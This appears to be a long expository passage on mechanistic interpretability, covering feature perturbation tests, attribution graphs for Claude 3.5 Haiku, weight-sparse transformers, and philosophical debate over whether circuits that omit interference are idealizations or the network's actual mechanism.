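| Contrastive | average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | the 33 most active directions | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO | a search for directions with a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Random differences | average difference between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
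| Principal components | directions in which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random | drawn at random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The first three rows are candidate features and the others are controls. The random differences are the most informative control because they differ from the contrastive directions only in that their paired prompts share no concept. The evidence is weakest for the MELBO directions, whose interval almost reaches 2.

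The contrastive result also held in five other open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Yi-1.5-9B, Qwen3-1.7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and across changes to the layers, threshold and distance measure. As the researchers rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily to about 2.

Even so, 2.4 is far from the clean rounding in the theory, perhaps because the candidate directions are only roughly right. To check, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim applied the test to a two-layer toy network that removes noise from 4 to 16 times as many features as it has neurons. They found that p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true features, but between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them, much like the values in language models. The exponent for a language model's true features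 could therefore be higher than the measured one. But the toy network has on/off features and an unusual activation function, and the researchers put little weight on its exact values.

They also discuss other explanations for the plateaus. The model could have acquired a general robustness in training, although this would not explain why candidate features differ from controls. Or it could pull any unusual activation back towards the region where its activations normally lie, without correcting features one by one. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with the highest exponents found some that did not otherwise behave like features, so an exponent above 2 is not enough to identify a feature.

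An exponent above 2 is also not enough to establish superposition, because a network with a separate neuron and cut-off for every feature would have one too. The contrastive tests used 33 directions in a layer with thousands of dimensions, which has room for all of them without overlap. The results agree with a prediction of the theory that they could have contradicted, but they don't show whether language models compute more functions than they have neurons.

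### From Dallas to Austin

If a model treats features separately, a graph of features may describe how it reaches an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorized the answer from similar sentences in its training data.

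Their method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025). A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which compute on each token's vector separately. The MLPs contain the polysemantic neurons, so the method replaces them with something easier to interpret:

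1. The researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a large set of sparse features that imitates the MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer, outputs 0 unless its input exceeds a threshold, and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and about 235 of them are active on an average token.
2. They run the original model on one prompt and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from the tokens before it. From then on, these patterns stay fixed, as do the factors by which the model rescales its activations.
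3. Where the transcoder's output differs from that of the original MLP, they add the difference back as an error node.
4. They connect active features with edges. The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation times a weight, and all the edges into a feature add up to its input.
5. They remove nodes and edges that have little influence on the answer, and group features with similar roles by hand.

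The result is an attribution graph. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas features and the capitals group then activate features that promote "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model takes the two steps and also uses a shortcut that bypasses Texas.

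### How much the features account for

Replacing all the MLPs at once changes a model considerably. Ameisen and colleagues replaced those in an 18-layer research model with a transcoder of 10 million features. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of the test prompts. They had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident, so this is the rate on harder cases. The two models differ partly because each layer works on the slightly wrong output of the layers before it, so errors build up.

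*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still puts the figure for full replacement at about 50 per cent. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports a similar accumulation in an image model. Replacing only the last layers kept the model's performance close to the original, but replacing all layers for all parts of the image degraded it.

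An attribution graph exactly matches the original model's activations and output on the prompt it was made for. This holds by construction, because the error nodes contain whatever the features miss, so the match would be exact even if the features were useless.

A more informative measure is how much of the answer depends on error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues report a score of 0.61 for one example, in which the 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". In that example, 61 per cent of the influence on the answer can be traced back through features to the words of the prompt. The other 39 per cent starts at error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. In a worse case, a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

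Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt. They estimate that even in these cases, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### What the interventions confirm

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, the features that promote capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the features that promote capitals, the model gave completions that were not capitals. They found the California features by asking the same question about Oakland. When they put these in place of the Texas features in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

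Exchanging the state resembles the interchange interventions on Networks A and B. If the model always went straight from Dallas to Austin, the exchange would not change the answer, so the change is good evidence for an intermediate step. The step does not seem unique to Haiku, because according to *ADAG* (2026), which automates the grouping and labelling of features, another team found a very similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

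But the test is looser than a true interchange intervention, which inserts exactly the value recorded on another input. Setting features to zero was often too weak to change the answer, so the researchers set them to negative multiples of their original values. They also often had to make newly inserted features much stronger than usual. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

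The procedure also guarantees some of the confirmed effects. It holds the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, so any effect on features before that layer just repeats weights already in the graph. The procedure does not guarantee effects on the final answer, which Lindsey and colleagues treat as the most important evidence.

The interventions also don't show that the model computes an AND. Suppose a model only adds up points and picks the name with the largest total. Its Texas features add one point to every Texan place name, and its capital features add one point to every capital, so Austin wins with two points. If inhibition turns the Texan points negative, another capital wins. If it turns the capital points negative, a Texan name that is not a capital wins. Replacing Texas with California makes Sacramento win. This model would therefore respond to the interventions in the same way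 as one that computes an AND. The networks that Newgas trained with many active features had the same ambiguity, since their outputs were weighted sums that became ANDs only after thresholding. One could distinguish addition from an AND by measuring how strongly the features that promote "Austin" respond to neither, one or both of their inputs.

The evidence for an AND is better in arithmetic. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Ameisen and colleagues found features in Haiku that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promote answers ending in 5. They call these lookup table features. The model has to recognize particular pairs first because a feature can't go directly from the two numbers to "the sum is 5". A feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus one from the second, so its inputs on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs on 1 + 3 and 2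 + 4. If the first two are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two is as well, so the feature also responds to a sum of 4 or 6.

For addition, the researchers also ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they could map exactly when each feature was active instead of guessing its meaning from examples. Interventions on 36 + 59 mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the ones place, and left the tens digit unchanged. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

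### What the graph leaves out

An attribution graph takes the attention patterns as given. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It leaves out the interesting step, in which attention finds "Sally" because it came right after an earlier "Aunt". The Dallas graph likewise shows the information that attention moved to the last token, but not why attention moved it.

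The graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. In Haiku, features for well-known people or things suppress the features for being unable to answer a question. To explain why the model answers at all, a researcher has to guess which inactive features were relevant and add them to the graph.

Cross-layer features can also make a computation look shorter than it is. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder with separate features for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced them all to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it has the wrong causal structure if the original model contains the chain it hides, in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other over several layers.

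Ameisen and colleagues tested how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. They also perturbed the 18-layer model and its error-corrected replacement in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over more layers the changes became less similar, and their sizes came to differ even more than their directions. By the criteria used here, an attribution graph matches the unrounded output with zero tolerance, but only on one prompt and only because of the error nodes, while under intervention it is a fair approximation over short distances.

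### One prompt at a time

A graph for a single prompt leaves out most of the interference weights. A graph for all prompts would need a weight for every pair of Haiku's 30 million features, or about 450 trillion weights. A ten-token prompt has about 2,350 active features if each token has the average number, and these form fewer than three million pairs. An edge is 0 if its source feature is off, however large the weight is, and a target feature that is off isn't in the graph. So interference between features that never occur together disappears without anyone identifying it.

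Many large weights appear to be of this kind. Ameisen and colleagues checked connections in the 18-layer model against a sample of about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion linked features that were never active together in the sample. A larger sample might contain a few cases where those weights are used.

The graph correctly includes interference between features that are active together, because it affects the answer. But other features are active on a different prompt, and the graph no longer applies. Ameisen and colleagues tried to obtain general weights by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly its two features are active together. This removed many connections between unrelated features, but it also underestimates inhibition, since a feature is never active together with one it always suppresses.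 They had more success with features that are active on addition problems, where most edges of a general graph were interpretable. They describe connections that hold on all inputs as the ultimate goal of circuit research and acknowledge that attribution graphs don't reach it.

### Networks trained to have few connections

Another way to get general circuits is to train a network with few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

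They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still reached a target loss when they froze every other part of the network at its average activation. The target was usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall training loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

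The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark.

Another task is to choose between one closing bracket and two at the end of a list, depending on whether the list is nested. The model detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the text so far. A second attention head then applies a threshold to the average to get a yes or no. This explanation predicts that the model will fail on long nested lists, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.02 among 100. It also predicts that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment will make the model close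 a flat list with two brackets. Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions, and dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists. The discrete rule "the list is nested, so close two brackets" would have predicted neither mistake, because it leaves out the size of the average.

Because they are sparse, these networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights were more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect that these networks will probably never match the most capable models.

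The circuits might still help explain dense models. In a preliminary experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the sparse model's feature for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. Changing a second feature, for whether a line should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

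The circuits in sparse models come closer to exactness than attribution graphs, because they apply to a whole task and need no error nodes. After thresholding, the quotation mark circuit is almost always right on its task. Adding edges can bring the loss as close to zero as desired, but loss is averaged over the task, so a low loss does not guarantee that the circuit's unrounded outputs match the full network's on each input. The researchers checked their descriptions of individual nodes by exchanging activations, but they don't consider freezing the rest of the network at its average activations a sufficient test. They would prefer a form of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right.

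The diagrams also omit some of the weights. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the quotation mark circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 edges, and further components that the diagram leaves out have another 1,217. But leaving out weights that are zero causes no error, and about 999 in 1,000 weights are zero in the sparsest models. Researchers have begun to explain the nonzero weights one at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that this works for a substantial fraction of them, far more than in dense models.

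On more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues still found some superposition, with concepts spread over several nodes that also served other purposes, though much less than in dense models. Wider networks might separate these concepts, but the researchers suggest that a small amount of superposition may be fundamentally advantageous, in which case some sharing would remain at any width.

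## The argument that circuits are idealizations

Every explanation leaves things out, so it is no great objection that a circuit does. A more serious charge is that a discrete circuit for a reasoning step misdescribes the network. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The network computes many steps in superposition.
2. Interference from other active features therefore changes the values that carry each step.
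3. A discrete circuit leaves this effect out, or implies that it doesn't exist.
4. A description that does either is not the network's actual mechanism.

If all four are true, then "both facts hold, so the conclusion holds" is at best an idealization of what the network does.

### How much superposition the argument needs

Computation in superposition certainly occurs in the hand-built designs, and there is good evidence for it in small networks trained to minimize the fourth power of the error. Nobody has shown that it occurs in language models, although the results of the perturbation tests on Gemma-2-9B are consistent with it.

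The argument doesn't require steps to share neurons. Interference arises whenever a step reads features that the network stores in overlapping directions. For example, the neuron that computes ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 2f₃ − 1) is used for only one AND, but feature 3 still affects it. The evidence that language models store features in overlapping directions is indirect, but it is stronger than the evidence that steps share neurons. Turner and colleagues also found many interference weights in a trained one-layer model.

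The premise fails for some steps in some networks. In the sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues trained, a few neurons with few connections determine which closing quotation mark the model predicts. To use the argument against a particular circuit, a critic needs evidence about the neurons in that circuit.

### The comparison with digital chips

Interference also doesn't always change a result. When only one of the three features in a plane is on, a ReLU removes all the interference. Digital chips are the best-known case in which a discrete description stays accurate despite continuous disturbances. The voltages in a chip vary all the time, but engineers regard the logic gates as the chip's real mechanism, not as a convenient fiction.

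They can do so because each gate restores its signal. In TTL, an older family of 5-volt chips, a gate outputs at most 0.4 volts for a 0 and at least 2.4 volts for a 1. The next gate accepts anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0 and anything from 2 volts upwards as a 1. A disturbance of up to 0.4 volts between two gates therefore has no effect on the logic, and it doesn't accumulate, because the second gate again outputs at most 0.4 or at least 2.4 volts.

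A correction layer does the same for the values that one step passes to the next. In a network with such layers, we would have about as much reason to call a Boolean circuit the mechanism as we have to call a logic diagram the mechanism of a chip.

Critics can point out that interference depends on which other features are on, whereas thermal noise in a wire does not depend on the data. Features that often occur together in text also interfere together, so errors can concentrate on certain subjects.

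Interference is also deterministic. Suppose a noisy gate makes a random error in one run out of 10,000. Running it three times and taking the majority reduces the error rate to about three in 100 million. A network produces the same interference every time it receives the same input, so repetition doesn't help. Rewording the input might help, because that changes which other features are active.

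Finally, someone can exploit interference, as adversarial examples show, while nobody can aim random noise at a target.

But chips also suffer from this kind of interference. A signal on one wire disturbs neighbouring wires in a way that depends on the data. In an attack called rowhammer, a program accesses some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Engineers still describe memory chips as storing bits. That description is correct in ordinary use but wrong about the attack, which they explain in terms of leaking charge. Dependence on the input and vulnerability to attack therefore limit the conditions under which a logical description is true, but neither is enough to disqualify it.

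Chips and language models still differ in two ways. First, manufacturers design and test chips so that every gate restores its signal, but nobody has shown that language models restore their features at every layer. Second, a gate in a chip has its own transistors, so an engineer can test or remove it alone, but the ANDs in a shared layer have no parts of their own. Even if a network rounded perfectly between layers, its logic diagram would describe what each layer computes but not which component computes it.

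### Leaving out and getting wrong

The third premise conflates abstraction with idealization, which philosophers of science distinguish. Abstraction omits detail, while idealization, as *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg 2007) defines it, deliberately introduces distortion into a theory. *SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024), a paper about explanations of AI systems, illustrates the difference with the map of the London Underground. The map omits details such as streets, but it also shows winding tunnels as neat lines, so a passenger who used it to work out a tunnel's shape would get the wrong answer.

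A circuit diagram can be either kind of description, because a missing edge can mean two things. Take the diagram with edges from features 1 and 2, and the neuron whose actual formula is ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 2f₃ − 1). One can read the diagram in at least four ways:

| What the diagram means | True of the neuron? | Kind of description |
|---|---|---|
| Features 1 and 2 excite the neuron | yes | abstraction |
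| Only features 1 and 2 affect the neuron | no | idealization |
| The output is always ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) | not when all three features are on | idealization |
| With at most two features on, the output is the AND of features 1 and 2 | yes | abstraction with a stated range |

Researchers who test circuits with causal abstraction are committed to more than the first reading, because a missing edge in a causal model means that there is no direct effect. If the variables stand for unrounded values, the diagram is false, because feature 3 changes those values. If they stand for rounded values, and rounding gives the right result on every input in the stated range, the diagram is true and merely omits the interference.

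A circuit therefore merely omits interference when researchers present it as a claim about rounded values on a stated range of inputs, or as a partial list of connections. It is false when they present it as a complete account of the unrounded values, or as a rule without exceptions when the network has exceptions. The same diagram can accompany any of these claims, so the text must specify which one is meant.

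Jones's *Don't Blame the Idealizations* (2013) supports the reading with a stated range. On this view, idealizing conditions help determine what a hypothesis claims, in a way that keeps them from making it false. The condition "at most two features are on" is then part of the claim about the neuron rather than a false assumption about the text.

This defence requires a way to check whether an input is in the range, but nobody has a complete list of a language model's features from which to count the active ones. It would also be easy to define the range in a way that makes the claim trivial. For example, "the circuit is correct whenever interference is too small to matter" is true of any circuit and predicts nothing.

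The third premise does not apply to some explanations. Attribution graphs include the interference between active features, and the discrete formula f₁(f₂ + f₃) accounts for every weight of the neuron used to compute two ANDs.

### What a mechanism has to include

The fourth premise is the most philosophical. Leading mechanists, philosophers who analyse explanations in terms of organized parts and what those parts do, reject it as it applies to omission, even though it sounds like their view. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) require a model of a mechanism to reveal some details about what is inside. They deny that it must describe every detail, or that adding detail always makes a model explain more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver has pointed out that an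 ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy.

The mechanists' requirement excludes what they call phenomenal models, which describe a system's inputs and outputs without its internal causal structure. "The model answers 'Austin' when someone asks for the capital of Texas" and a truth table are both examples. The circuit with two gates meets the requirement for Network A, where its intermediate value t corresponds to a neuron, but not for Network B, which produces the same outputs in a different way. Mechanists therefore require an explanation to do more than match the thresholded outputs, but they don't require it to account for every weight.

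Siegel and Craver also distinguish two questions that the ideal gas law might be used to answer. The law helps explain why a balloon pops when someone heats it with a hair dryer, because it describes how a change in temperature affects volume and pressure. When the question is why gases expand when heated, the law only restates that fact in mathematical form, and an answer has to describe the molecules.

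The same distinction applies to circuits. Saying that the features for Texas and for capitals were on may be a correct and sufficient explanation of why the features for "Austin" came on. Explaining why those features have this effect requires describing neurons. In a shared layer, that means describing averages over many neurons, most of which also read other features. A circuit can thus explain a particular output without explaining how the layer implements the step, so calling it "the mechanism" may be correct only as an explanation of the output.

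False assumptions are harder to justify than omissions, and Sullivan discusses Michael Strevens's influential defence of them. On his view, a good idealization simplifies by distorting only factors that make no difference to what it explains. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules don't interact, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions hardly affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Physicists can add the interactions back as a series of correction terms, and under these conditions each further term contributes less. At high pressure the interactions do make a difference, and physicists need another law, such as Van der Waals's. Sullivan adds that the simple law remains valuable even when a more accurate one exists, because it shows which factors don't matter.

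By this standard, a circuit that omits interference may be acceptable for one question and not for another. If researchers want to explain why a model usually answers "Austin", they can ignore interference that never changes the answer. But interference may be the whole explanation for a wrong answer on one prompt, in which case the circuit would not help.

Ernan McMullin offered a different justification. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* summarizes it as the view that scientists may simplify a model to make it manageable if they can, at least in principle, replace the simplifications as science progresses. In a neural network this is always possible, because researchers have all the weights. But in practice the corrections don't shrink as they do in a dilute gas. In the tiny language model that Turner and colleagues studied, the benefit was spread over millions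 of effective weights, so adding a few edges to a short diagram would not make it accurate.

That may be too strict a test. In *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, Luo and Chua (2026) use examples from physics to argue that philosophers' standard account of removing idealizations has become too idealized. They count more procedures as removing an idealization, including some that end further from a realistic description. For a circuit, a comparable procedure might be to add the strongest missing edges and show that the predictions improve as expected, without adding everything that is missing.

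Strevens's defence requires a clean division between what matters and what doesn't. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that many scientific models can't be divided into accurate and distorted parts, and that many idealizations distort factors that make a difference. Superposition gives this objection some force, because intended weights and interference weights depend on the same directions. So although a table of effective weights can be described as "the true circuit plus some irrelevant noise", the network has no two parts that match this description.

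Biology gives a reason to doubt the fourth premise. According to *The idealization of causation in mechanistic explanation*, explanations across the life sciences routinely and deliberately misrepresent causal relations, which conflicts with mechanists' own demand for accuracy about the factors that make a difference. If the premise is right, many accepted biological mechanisms are not mechanisms either. A critic could answer that biologists have little choice but to idealize because they can't measure every molecule, while interpretability researchers can read every weight. But being able to read every weight doesn't make a description of all of them understandable.

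### One mechanism or several levels

Recent papers on the philosophy of interpretability differ on how strict the field's standards for explanations should be. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field as the search for explanations that are about the model itself, causal, mechanistic, open to refutation, and "ontic", which roughly means that they refer to things that really exist in the network. An explanation that refers to an AND gate with no neurons of its own meets this last condition only if a rounded value, or a pattern spread over many neurons, counts as a real thing.

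Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object to the search for one true way to divide a network into parts. In the brain, a nerve cell's firing is a single event in one mechanism, and another mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels, produces that event. Neither level is more mechanistic than the other. By the same reasoning, logic gates and shared neurons could both be mechanisms of one network, and the word "actual" in the fourth premise would exclude one of them without good reason.

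This reply works when the lower level explains the upper one. In the hand-built layers, for example, averages over shared neurons produce the ANDs. But the reply does not make every circuit acceptable. Many of the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found in a single XOR network assign different gates to the same neurons. Those circuits conflict at the same level, so distinguishing between levels can't reconcile them.

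### Two networks with the same intended connections

A thought experiment helps to decide whether interference belongs to the mechanism. Suppose that two networks, P and Q, have learned the AND of features 1 and 2 from the same data but started from different random weights. A different feature interferes in each:

P: ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 2f₃ − 1)

Q: ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 2f₄ − 1)

The outputs of P and Q differ only when features 1 and 2 are on together with exactly one of features 3 and 4. If each feature is on one time in a hundred, independently of the others, this happens on about two inputs in a million. The question is whether P and Q contain one mechanism or two.

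The argument that the two networks share a mechanism is that the same facts explain their correct answers. Features 1 and 2 excite the neuron, and the bias keeps it from activating unless both are present. Engineers say that two copies of a chip contain the same circuit even though their wires disturb each other in slightly different ways. If every difference in interference produced a new mechanism, hardly any two networks would share one, and it would make little sense to report that a circuit in Llama resembles the Dallas circuit in Haiku.

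The case for two is that the networks respond differently to the same change. When features 1 and 2 are on, turning on feature 3 silences the neuron in P and does nothing in Q. Predicting when the network will fail therefore requires knowing whether it is P or Q.

Even with a formal definition of a circuit, whether P and Q have the same circuit depends on which inputs the definition covers. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes the optimal circuit as the smallest set of edges that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged when one removes all other edges. If "behaviour" covers every input, P's circuit includes the edge from feature 3 and Q's includes the edge from feature 4, so the circuits differ. If it covers only inputs with at most two active features, both circuits consist of the same two edges.

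Another test is to ask whether the interference contributes to the right answers. Deleting the weight of −2 from P corrects its one error and does no harm, and the same is true of Q. This favours the view that they contain one mechanism with different flaws. But suppose that Q instead computes

ReLU(f₁ + f₂ + f₄ − f₅ − 1),

where features 4 and 5 nearly always occur together. Their effects then cancel, and Q is almost always right. Without the edge from feature 5, Q would give a false alarm whenever features 1 and 4 were on without feature 2. An explanation of why this network is right on ordinary inputs has to mention the cancellation, so it is more reasonable to say that its mechanism differs from that of P. Even here the test is not decisive, because deleting both edges at once would do no harm.

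One could also try to identify the shared mechanism with the imagined larger network, in which each feature has its own neuron. Olah and colleagues say that interference weights would disappear if training could continue in this expanded form. P and Q would then become alike. But they call this a simplification. Features are often not perfectly separate, so some interference weights reduce the training loss very slightly, and removing them would require a small penalty on weights. The expanded network might also learn new connections that had no counterpart in the compressed one. It would then contain a mechanism that neither P nor Q has, so it is not a reliable guide to what the two networks already share.

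### Features may be the wrong units

The argument about interference assumes that the network's state consists of features, and the dispute is only over how they are connected. A more radical objection is that features are the wrong units. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues this in a 2024 essay on the strong feature hypothesis, which holds that a network stores practically everything it uses along directions in its activations and that each of these directions has a single meaning people can recognize. Smith accepts that networks store many things along directions, but he doubts both of these stronger claims.

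If Smith is right, no exact graph of features exists, however large, so a circuit made of features can't be an approximation to one. The four premises would then understate the problem, because they concern the missing edges and not the nodes.

One of Smith's reasons, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can behave as if it followed a rule that no part of it represents. The bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues found can illustrate this. It closes too few brackets on long nested lists, as if it followed the rule that long lists are never nested, but this is only a side effect of averaging. No neuron represents the rule, and a catalogue of the model's features would not include it.

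In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that it should have been more confident. He also stressed a regress: if a network understands "Texas" by activating a feature for Texas, one still has to explain how that feature comes to be about Texas. Smith proposes starting with what a component does in the network and working out its meaning from there. Williams and colleagues draw a related distinction between a vehicle, the internal component that carries information, and its content, the thing it represents. Researchers use "feature" for both. Distinguishing the two lets researchers describe a direction as a real working part of the network even when its content is hard to put into words.

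Curved representations raise a more concrete problem. Olah (2024), in *What is a Linear Representation?*, returned to the definition of a linear representation after Engels and colleagues published work on features with several dimensions. Suppose that a model arranges the seven days of the week evenly around a circle in a plane. If one treats each day as a separate feature with its own direction, the readout for Monday is:

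| Day in the text | Readout for Monday |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1 |
| Tuesday or Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday or Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday or Friday | −0.90 |

If researchers describe the days as seven features, everything below the first row is interference, and a circuit should ignore it. If they treat the circle as the unit, the same numbers show how close two days are, and the model can find the day three days later by rotating the vector three sevenths of a turn. The amount of interference in a network therefore depends partly on the units researchers choose, and so does the claim that a circuit leaves interference out.

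Defenders of features can respond by counting the circle as one two-dimensional feature. In the comments on the essay, Smith calls this kind of response common and says that a vague hypothesis is hard to disprove. Smith thinks real counter-evidence would be a mechanism that plainly does something in the network but is hard to describe in terms of directions. One commenter doubts that existing methods can distinguish a network without linear features from one with linear features that people can't interpret.

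The objection casts doubt on whether enough circuits of this kind would add up to a complete account of the model, but it doesn't invalidate individual results. Replacing the Texas features with California features did change Haiku's answer to "Sacramento", whatever else the model contains.

### How exact a circuit has to be

If the right description of a network depends on the question, how exact it needs to be may depend on its use. Williams and colleagues take a similar view. They think researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well it mirrors a supposed real structure.

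Not every convenient falsehood is an acceptable idealization. Sullivan describes a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that, to reduce computation, assumed deposits from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while deposits from farms could travel much further. This shifted blame from highways to farms, distorting the comparison people were using the model to make, and the modellers later had to drop the assumption.

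A circuit that leaves out interference can fail in the same way. With features as rare as in the earlier examples, the two-edge diagram is wrong on only one input in a million, which is good enough to predict typical behaviour. If a service processed a billion such inputs a day, the diagram would still be wrong on about a thousand of them. Someone who knew about feature 3 could cause the error at will, so no error rate above zero is low enough for ruling out failures. To rule them out, researchers would have to bound the effect of every weight they leave out, or prove that the network rounds it away on all permitted inputs.

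Smith's objection to features also matters more for some purposes than for others. An incomplete set of features can be enough to show that a model represents something dangerous, because researchers only need to find one such representation and confirm what it does. Showing that a model contains nothing dangerous would require a method that can't miss anything, including rules that no feature represents.

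There is some evidence that researchers can be too willing to call a distortion harmless. According to Sullivan, Will Fleisher claims that feature importance methods, which score how much each input contributed to a decision, are idealizations of the acceptable kind that Strevens describes. Sullivan examined these methods, and others that look for the smallest change that would reverse a decision, and found that they often fail to meet Strevens's standard. Under the framework in *SIDEs*, researchers should specify the purpose of an idealization and the rule they will use to measure its success. For a circuit, that would mean publishing the range of inputs, the tolerance and the intended use with the diagram.

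*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a researcher who works on sparse circuits, defends the more demanding goal of fully understanding how networks work against a recent turn to more pragmatic methods. It calls for circuits that are both simple and rigorously faithful, partly for the practical reason that understanding the mechanism can make it much easier to find out what is really going on. This is a fair objection to tailoring every circuit to one use, because researchers often don't know in advance what they will need a circuit for. Someone who maps how a model looks up state capitals may later want to know why it gave a strange answer, and the cause may be an edge that the map left out as irrelevant.
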